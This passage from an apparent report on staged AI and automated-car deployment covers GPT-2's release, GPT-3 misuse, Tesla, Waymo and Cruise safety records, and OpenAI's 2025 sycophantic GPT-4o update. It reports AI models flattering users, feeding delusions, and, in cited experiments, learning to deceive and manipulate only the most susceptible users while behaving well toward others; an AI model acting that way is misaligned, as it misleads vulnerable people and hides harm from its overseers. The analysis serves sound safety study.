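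Two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, came to the opposite conclusion. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted Grover's code and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing from Google. It predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried, and they published the weights in August. They argued that secrecy offered little protection because so many people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to recognise the output of other large models.

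The public therefore went without a model of GPT-2's full size for about six months rather than nine. By November other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI completed its staged release anyway to give future developers a full example of the process.

The delay still had some value. It gave the partners time to work, gave OpenAI and other developers time to discuss when to publish, and produced a legal agreement that other organisations could reuse for sharing unreleased models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, recommends that outsiders audit a model during a staged release. But developers usually choose the auditors, who may then fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, so the report proposes that a neutral board choose them instead. OpenAI selected GPT-2's partners itself, although the Middlebury findings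 were unflattering.

Looking back in 2024, Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later moved to the AI company Anthropic, compared predicting AI risks to investing, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Holding back a model gives the developer limited time, so it works only if the developer roughly predicts when the danger will come and uses the time to prepare.

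### What OpenAI learned from its API

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, gave approved developers and researchers access through an API, and reviewed what they planned to build. It described the results in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022).

OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. It detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI wrote that it had not anticipated some of these uses, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common. Spam was in the second group, since OpenAI had listed it as a concern in February 2019. A closed test could have shown that GPT-3 was able to write an advertisement for a fake cure, but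 not how many customers would want one.

OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. When it tried longer answers with a small number of customers, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts, which can make a misleading story look popular, might be the greater danger. This is a good example of learning from use, and it required only a limited release to a few customers, not access for everyone.

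The API also exposed problems with the standard tests of the time. Some measured only one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others combined many problems as "toxicity". Customers wanted GPT-3 to write, but many tests used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those that people typed. The tests also missed erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse. The company built its own measures of toxicity and its own classifiers, which sort text into categories such as hate speech, harassment and self-harm. It used both to improve the training data for later models.

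OpenAI could have found some of the faults without customers. When it first worked on GPT-3, it thought of the model as an internal research project and did less to remove toxic text from the training data than it might have done for a product. It also took longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them, though a company can foresee the need for such a policy before it has any customers.

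Outsiders could check little of this. OpenAI did not say how many customers it had, how it defined misuse, or how many cases it thought it had missed, so "hundreds" could be a large or tiny share of its users. It had also designed its detection system around the risks it expected, so it probably missed more of the misuse it had not expected, and the real pattern may have differed from its predictions even more than it reported. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but gave none in the post. Someone with access to the API could test how GPT-3 answered a given request, and anyone could read the public benchmarks and judge whether OpenAI's criticisms were fair, but only OpenAI could see what its customers had been asking for.

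### The dispute of March 2025

In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI gave a different explanation of its caution over GPT-2. The company wrote that it used to imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the cognitive work a person can, arriving at a single moment. In such a "discontinuous" world, developers learn little about the dangerous system from the harmless ones before it, and can only practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

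Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, replied that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. According to Nolan, he argued that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it. He said none of the caution had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

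The 2019 announcements, which Brundage helped to write, mostly support his account. In them, OpenAI justified the delay by the risk of disinformation, spam and abuse, and did not mention AGI. OpenAI's version has some basis, because the company treated GPT-2 partly as practice. In February 2019 it described the decision to delay as a possible early sign of safety concerns that it expected to grow, and it completed the release in November mainly as an example to others. But practising for risks that grow over time makes just as much sense if progress is continuous. Brundage's account also simplifies events slightly, since OpenAI announced the staged plan only in May, and most of the lessons came from research partners rather than from public use.

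This disagreement about history affects how developers treat the next warning. If OpenAI was careful with GPT-2 only because of a theory it has since abandoned, it can more easily dismiss similar caution today. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that the fears look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew in February 2019 what a model like GPT-2 would do. He adds that iterative deployment lets a developer test whether a model is harmless while it can still switch the model off, and that OpenAI did this with GPT-2. He is wrong about GPT-2, because OpenAI could never have recalled the weights it published, but his description fits GPT-3's API. Developers returned to limited releases for their strongest models in 2026, so this kind of caution evidently does not depend on the theory OpenAI abandoned.

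Two outside critics doubted the policy itself. Robert Trager, who favours frequent releases with small changes, told Nolan that this might not be practical for OpenAI because some of its new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. He was not convinced by the company's argument that the effects would differ little from one system to the next. Hamza Chaudhry said that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful capabilities and behaviours before the developer has fully mitigated them, an objection that applies even when the changes are small. The earlier calculation supports his objection, because starting with 1% of users did not reduce the 150 harms that came before discovery.

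### When does a lesson carry over to the next model?

A model's abilities can improve smoothly while the harm it can do increases suddenly. Suppose a fraud takes 50 steps and fails if any one goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the fraud in about 0.5% of attempts (0.9^50), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 60%. A developer that releases only these two models will conclude from the first that its products are useless for fraud. If it also releases versions at 92%, 94%, 96% and 98%, it can watch the success rate rise to about 1.5%, 4.5%, 13% and 36%. The example is simplified, since people can correct a model's mistakes in a real fraud, but it shows why Trager wants the changes to be small. Even with small changes, the developer has to look for fraud, and some people will lose money at every stage.

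OpenAI did not find misuse of GPT-2, but that result was of little use in predicting misuse of GPT-3. The company itself wrote in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent. Finding a fault in one model is more useful for testing the next, because testers then have something specific to look for, even if the next model fails in a different way. Microsoft learned from Tay to expect hostile users, for example, but Bing later went wrong with a patient user.

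What developers learn about users probably stays useful longer than what they learn about a particular model. Someone who used GPT-3 to advertise fake medicine had the same reason to use its successor. OpenAI's classifiers could also remain useful after it replaced the model it built them for, at least while users kept misbehaving in similar ways. But these lessons depend on the kind of product. In 2022 OpenAI warned that its conclusions applied mainly to companies offering models through an API. A business that uses an API to write advertisements will run into different problems from a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night.

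Lessons from earlier models are even less reliable for a model trained with a new method, so its first users take more of the risk. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI accepts that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also describes chain-of-thought models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, as a new paradigm, and proposes to learn how to make them safe by studying their use in the real world.

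Mowshowitz thinks that several of OpenAI's models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and its reasoning model o1, may already have been jumps of this kind. He still supports iterative deployment for current systems, provided developers use it partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI had something like a stopping rule in August 2019, when it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to release the largest one. It did not say what finding would be serious enough. By November the Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI released the full model anyway. Stopping then would have achieved very little, because the Brown students' copy was already public.

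## Automated cars on public roads: Tesla and Waymo

Governments count road deaths and estimate how far people drive, so researchers can compare automated cars with human drivers. Chatbots have no such benchmark. Tesla sells its customers software that steers and brakes while they supervise from the driver's seat, and improves it through updates. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis without drivers. It began with trained staff in the driver's seat, then carried selected riders, and later opened to the public one city at a time.

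An automated car that fails on the road can kill bystanders, so it is important, but very hard, to find out how safe it is before its release.

### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. If a car has exactly that death rate, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death is very nearly e^(−*n* × 1.09 × 10^−8). Once this chance falls to 5%, a clean record is strong evidence that the car is no worse than human drivers. The distance required is

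*n* = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

This applies the earlier exposure formula, assuming that every death is noticed. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

A car that is safer than a human driver can easily fail this test. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the developer needs about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

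Other questions about deaths take even longer to answer, while injuries are common enough to study much sooner. Kalra and Paddock gave these distances, all for 95% confidence:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
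| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

(The last row gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

Human driving also changes. The American death rate has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might be worse than them by the end. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation, staged scenarios and pilot studies. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with these methods.

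### Checking a simulation against the road

Engineers can simulate billions of miles on a computer and stage dangerous situations on a test track as often as they like. But if the simulated pedestrians always look before crossing, the simulation will predict too few deaths however long it runs, because real pedestrians sometimes don't look.

The developer can check a simulation against real driving for common events, such as hard braking and minor collisions. To check the predicted death rate directly, it would need the hundreds of millions of road miles that the simulation was meant to replace. Otherwise it has to assume that a simulation that predicts minor collisions accurately also predicts deaths accurately. Outsiders have trouble checking even the common events because companies, according to another RAND report, share little of their data.

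In her testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Kalra (2017) asked for independent validation of any new test method and cited airbags as a warning. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimated that airbags would save about 9,000 lives a year. They saved 8,369 lives in the 14 years to 2001, and between 2,000 and 3,000 a year after that. More people had started wearing seat belts, so airbags prevented fewer deaths. Early airbags also killed 291 people between 1990 and mid-2008, because they inflated hard enough to protect an adult man without a seat belt. Children, older people and small women were most at risk. Crash tests with smaller dummies could have revealed that danger, but crash tests could not have predicted how many people would wear seat belts.

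Kalra also described a way to collect road miles without letting new software drive. In "shadow mode", which Tesla announced in 2016, the software runs in a customer's car and makes decisions that the car does not carry out. Engineers then compare those decisions with the driver's actions. This adds no risk for bystanders, but if the software would have braked and the driver did not, engineers cannot learn how the car behind would have reacted. Kalra considered the method promising but unproven.

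### What it costs to wait

Delaying the release of automated cars can also lead to deaths, in crashes that a better car might have avoided. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) described a way to estimate road deaths over decades instead of judging a car only on the day of its release. They used it in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* to compare releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

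RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures RAND examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long term in every future RAND examined. It also did so in the short term "in nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

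Cars that are 10% safer save few lives by themselves. If 35,000 people die on the roads each year and these cars drive 5% of the miles, they prevent about 175 deaths a year. Once they are 90% safer and drive half of the miles, they prevent about 15,750. Most of the 1.1 million lives therefore depend on the later cars, and the argument for early release depends on whether it brings those cars into wide use sooner.

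Kalra and Groves assumed that automated cars would improve sooner if they were widely used sooner, because the software improves with the miles it drives. They acknowledged that waiting would cause few or no additional deaths if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but thought this implausible. They also left the effects of a public backlash out of their estimates. Kalra told RAND that one bad crash could halt the industry, and that the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the study.

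The two RAND studies are hard to put into practice together. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a developer's cars would need to drive about 51 billion miles to show that they cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, so a regulator could not confirm this before release. A company that believed its car was 10% safer might release one that was 10% more dangerous and take years to find out. Kalra said in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that no one yet knew how regulators would recognise a safe enough car.

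### Tesla's customers and Waymo's staff

Tesla switched on its Autopilot software in Model S cars in October 2015. It updated the software that December and again in August 2016, partly using data the cars had recorded on the road, a practice it called "fleet learning". Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said customers had driven 222 million miles with Autopilot by October 2016.

Its more ambitious product, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles city streets. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) explains that FSD is still a driver-assistance system and that the driver must pay full attention. This is iterative deployment on a very large scale, with about 2.9 million cars equipped for FSD in the United States. The customers who buy the software are also responsible for catching its mistakes.

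Waymo, which started in 2009 as a Google project, released its service in stages. By 2015 its test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles with trained staff ready to take over. It invited selected residents of Phoenix to ride in 2017, opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020, and then expanded to other cities.

Waymo also owns its taxis, so it can restrict all of them at once. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded road but still drove into the water. The company tightened its weather restrictions and sent out an interim software update the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. In this industry a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the repair is often a software update.

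Tesla now runs a driverless service as well. On 3 September 2026 it began carrying paying passengers in Austin in a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla told NHTSA it would add vehicles and locations gradually.

### What the 2026 crash figures measure

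Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares their crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
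| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it took the crash data from federally required reports. It also publishes the underlying data and uses methods that its researchers have described in peer-reviewed papers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

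The comparison is limited to surface streets and adjusts for location but not time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a Waymo car is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The evidence on deaths alone is thin because human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles at the national rate, and Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

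No comparable figures exist for Tesla. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three crashes in federal filings in November. The software was reported as engaged in each, which does not prove that it caused the crash. The filings are also heavily redacted. Without the number of miles driven, we can't tell from three fatal crashes whether Tesla's safety record is very good or very bad.

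Tesla publishes its own averages of miles between crashes, but customers choose when to switch the software on, and many do so on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. A supervised car's crash record also depends on its driver. If drivers correct 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, only one can cause a crash, and nobody can tell from the crash rate how the software would do alone. Companies must report quite minor crashes of driverless cars, but only more serious ones involving driver-assistance systems.

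After a fatal Autopilot crash, NHTSA reported that Teslas with Autopilot had 40% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed than earlier Teslas. Kalra objected that the regulator gave neither the number of miles nor the statistical significance, so nobody could judge the claim.

Waymo's figures allow a rough check on RAND's assumption that cars need widespread use to become much safer. In their first 71.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in 34 crashes in which an airbag opened, 71% fewer than expected. By June 2026, after about 200 million more miles, the total was about 80. The rate fell from 0.48 crashes per million miles in the first period to about 0.23 in the second. The cars probably improved with use, although changes in where they drove may explain part of the fall. But the early 71% reduction was already near RAND's stricter threshold of 75%, while the fleet was still small. A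 developer can apparently achieve much of the improvement in a few cities before selling cars to the whole country, which weakens RAND's case against waiting.

Miles alone don't seem to determine how fast a car improves, either. Tesla's customers had driven 222 million Autopilot miles almost ten years before Waymo's driverless total reached 271 million, yet Tesla put its first Cybercabs into service only in 2026. A large fleet of customers therefore doesn't guarantee an early driverless car. Waymo's method of release may not explain the difference, since the companies also use different sensors and maps.

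### School buses and roadworks

Every American state forbids drivers to pass a school bus stopped with its stop sign out. In September 2025 the Atlanta station WXIA-TV showed a Waymo car driving around one. The Austin school district then documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. NPR reported that a pupil was still in the road during one of them. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the cars had driven.

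Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that software updates completed by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but he gave no numbers (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. Eleven months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Later changes may have helped, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

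Waymo could have found this failure on a closed course, using a parked bus with its stop sign out. The test would have had to continue after the car stopped, because Reuters describes cars that slowed or stopped at first and then drove on.

Construction zones caused similar problems. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a repair. The cars were back on freeways by November, but after more of these incidents California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that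 Waymo then stopped its freeway service nationwide and filed another recall, but had still not finished a repair.

Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it had said in December that the school-bus fault had injured nobody, so neither fault appears in its crash statistics. A company that measured safety only by crashes would not notice that its cars were driving past stopped school buses until one hit a child. In Austin, noticing these violations depended on a school district that kept its own count.

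### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

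Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's public statements described only the collision. In meetings with regulators, staff played a video without mentioning the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the picture. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not conclude that the company had set out to deceive anyone.

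California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped its driverless service everywhere. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

The human driver caused the first collision, and few testers would have predicted the exact sequence. But what a car should do after hitting someone is an obvious question, and engineers could have tested it with a dummy on a track. The accident, which badly hurt a woman, showed that the software could pull over with a person underneath. Cruise learned this within hours. It was the most important result of an experiment whose risk the public bore, but the company kept it to itself. Other developers needed it to check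 their own cars, and regulators needed it to decide whether Cruise's fleet should stay on the road.

### Who agreed to what

Tesla says it has repeatedly told customers that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene. By December 2025, NHTSA was examining 62 complaints that FSD had run red lights, driven on the wrong side of the road or committed similar violations. Ott reports that many of the drivers involved in accidents said the car gave them no warning before it behaved erratically.

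Those drivers had agreed to supervise, but supervising is hard because software that drives well for hours gives people little reason to keep watching. When it makes a mistake, they may have only a second or two to correct it. Critics also say the name "Full Self-Driving" encourages drivers to trust the software too much. Tesla has dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing to avoid a suspension of its California licence, according to Fox Business. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers, and four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the new warnings were enough.

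Trained drivers can also stop watching the road. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The employee in the driver's seat had been watching a video on her phone. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, a fault that a test with a dummy would have found.

Like Herzberg, Naibel Benavides had not agreed to the risks of automated driving. She was standing beside a parked car in Florida in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit and killed her. Its driver, who had been reaching for his phone, could not accept those risks on her behalf. In 2025 a jury held Tesla partly responsible, although the driver had accepted the duty to supervise the car.

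Waymo has a serious argument that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, and that its cars injure far fewer of them. But an average can conceal harm to a particular group. Airbags, for example, saved adults but killed children. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school. According to Motor1, Waymo said that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 and hit the child more slowly than an attentive human driver would have. A careful driver, though, might have been going slower than 17 before braking. Federal investigators are examining the case. NHTSA is also considering a petition that alleges, based on three videos, that Tesla's driverless taxis speed near schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

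Pedestrians rarely have anyone to object to automated cars on their behalf, but in 2025 the Austin school district did so for its pupils. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, while children were travelling. SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?* (2025) reports that Waymo refused. Waymo had announced one repair by then, but most of the violations NHTSA later examined happened after the refusal.

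## ChatGPT's GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company started withdrawing it four days later. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this failure because OpenAI published an account of its tests and the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. GPT-4o had been sycophantic before the update and remained so after the rollback, and families have since sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on the model. In early 2025 nobody was counting the people whose delusions a chatbot had made worse, so OpenAI could learn about them only if somebody complained or if it searched for cases itself.

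### From launch to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check that the company ran before an update. Fixed sets of questions measured the model's ability at maths, coding and conversation. Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do, but also included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it felt to use, which the company called a "vibe check". A small share of users received the new version in an A/B test.

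For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and put the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety into A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the *Times* investigation, reports that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it every day. OpenAI's account says that users in the test seemed to like the new version, but does not say that they came back more often.

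Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check and said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it praised users extravagantly. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had created a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, in which case OpenAI had the warning but no procedure that required it to respond.

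OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but an update did not have to pass any test for it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. In a simple version, testers ask a model each question twice, once with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes. A closed test could therefore have found the fault, and OpenAI's own testers did notice something wrong. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against good results from the other tests, and it decided to launch HH, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

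| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Decided to withdraw HH, and changed its standing instructions late that night to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

Users had complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI finished the rollback about two days after deciding on it, half the time it took in the invented example at the start of this report. But the update had gone from a small A/B test to everyone in about a day, so staging did little to limit how many people were exposed. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

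### How a thumbs-up turns into flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct and another whether it is safe, and OpenAI decides how much each counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers.

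A small example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Someone asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are:

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

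The candid answer scores higher overall as long as *w* is less than one third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main signal still favours candour.

OpenAI gave a similar explanation. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

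Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and then used its predictions as a reward. Such a predictor only approximates what people like, and GPT-4o could learn to exploit its errors. Lambert also wonders who regularly presses the thumbs-up button. People press thumbs-down when they are annoyed, but the reasons for a thumbs-up are less obvious, and the people who bother may not be typical. He quotes John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. An independent rater has no personal reason to enjoy praise meant for someone else.

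### Why the A/B test favoured HH

An A/B test that measures ratings and return visits tends to favour flattery, even when it harms the user. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version for a week, and it feeds the delusions of 70 of them. If those 70 use ChatGPT on seven days instead of three, their deterioration slightly raises the version's score, by 280 days of use. The test may also end too early, since some of the people Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe were caught up in their conversations for weeks or months.

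Lambert attributes the episode to a training and evaluation error, not to a deliberate decision by OpenAI to make ChatGPT flattering. He says that the people who train behaviour at the leading companies, some of whom he has spoken to, are not thinking about how to retain users. He may well be right about their motives, but the *Times* reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned had become an important measure at OpenAI. A company that builds several versions and keeps the one that people return to most selects for whatever brings them back, even if no engineer was aiming for that.

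He is more persuasive when he argues that the decision was difficult. He estimates that OpenAI had perhaps a hundred or more signals to check before a release, that nearly all of them looked good, and that models often feel strange. A company that delayed every update because a few testers had doubts would release very little. But the doubts at OpenAI were about the chatbot's manner, and they came from the team whose job was to judge it.

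### Experiments on training with user feedback

Researchers had tested this kind of training before OpenAI's update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-style conversations and booking a trip. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter the training examples, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

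Another language model played the users in these experiments, so the results don't show how often real people would reward manipulation. They still illustrate why an average score is a poor safeguard. HH flattered almost everyone, and OpenAI's most vocal users noticed within hours. If it had flattered only people on the edge of a delusion, those users would have had nothing to complain about.

Later work with real people supports the idea that they reward sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Sycophantic answers about a personal conflict left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test that measured ratings and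 return visits would have favored the sycophantic model, even though it was worse for participants.

### The version OpenAI restored

The rollback returned users to GG, a version of GPT-4o from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because doing so would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

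HH was so much worse than GG that GG looked acceptable by comparison. OpenAI had run a similar risk with GPT-2 when it judged the largest model by how little it added to the previous one. The GPT-4o rollback removed only the latest part of an increase that had begun with at least one earlier update.

There were signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails and asked colleagues to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that this "got it on our radar". Compared with the earlier cases, this was an excellent report because it reached the chief executive directly, but OpenAI still released a more flattering version a month later.

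Everyone had HH for about four days before the rollback, and GPT-4o then remained the default for more than three months, until August. The quick repair of HH was a success for iterative deployment, but it could not have helped Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. He died on 11 April, two weeks before HH came out.

### Warnings since 2020

OpenAI's investigations team monitored ChatGPT use for fraud, foreign influence operations and child sexual abuse material. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The noticing rate in the earlier calculation was therefore close to zero for this kind of harm unless the user, a relative or a journalist contacted the company.

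OpenAI already had reasons to look for harm to users. In 2020 it supplied the language model behind Replika, an app on which people create AI friends, and many users fell in love with them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled that when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. His colleague Gretchen Krueger tested OpenAI's model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Some staff wanted to stop Replika from using the model, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

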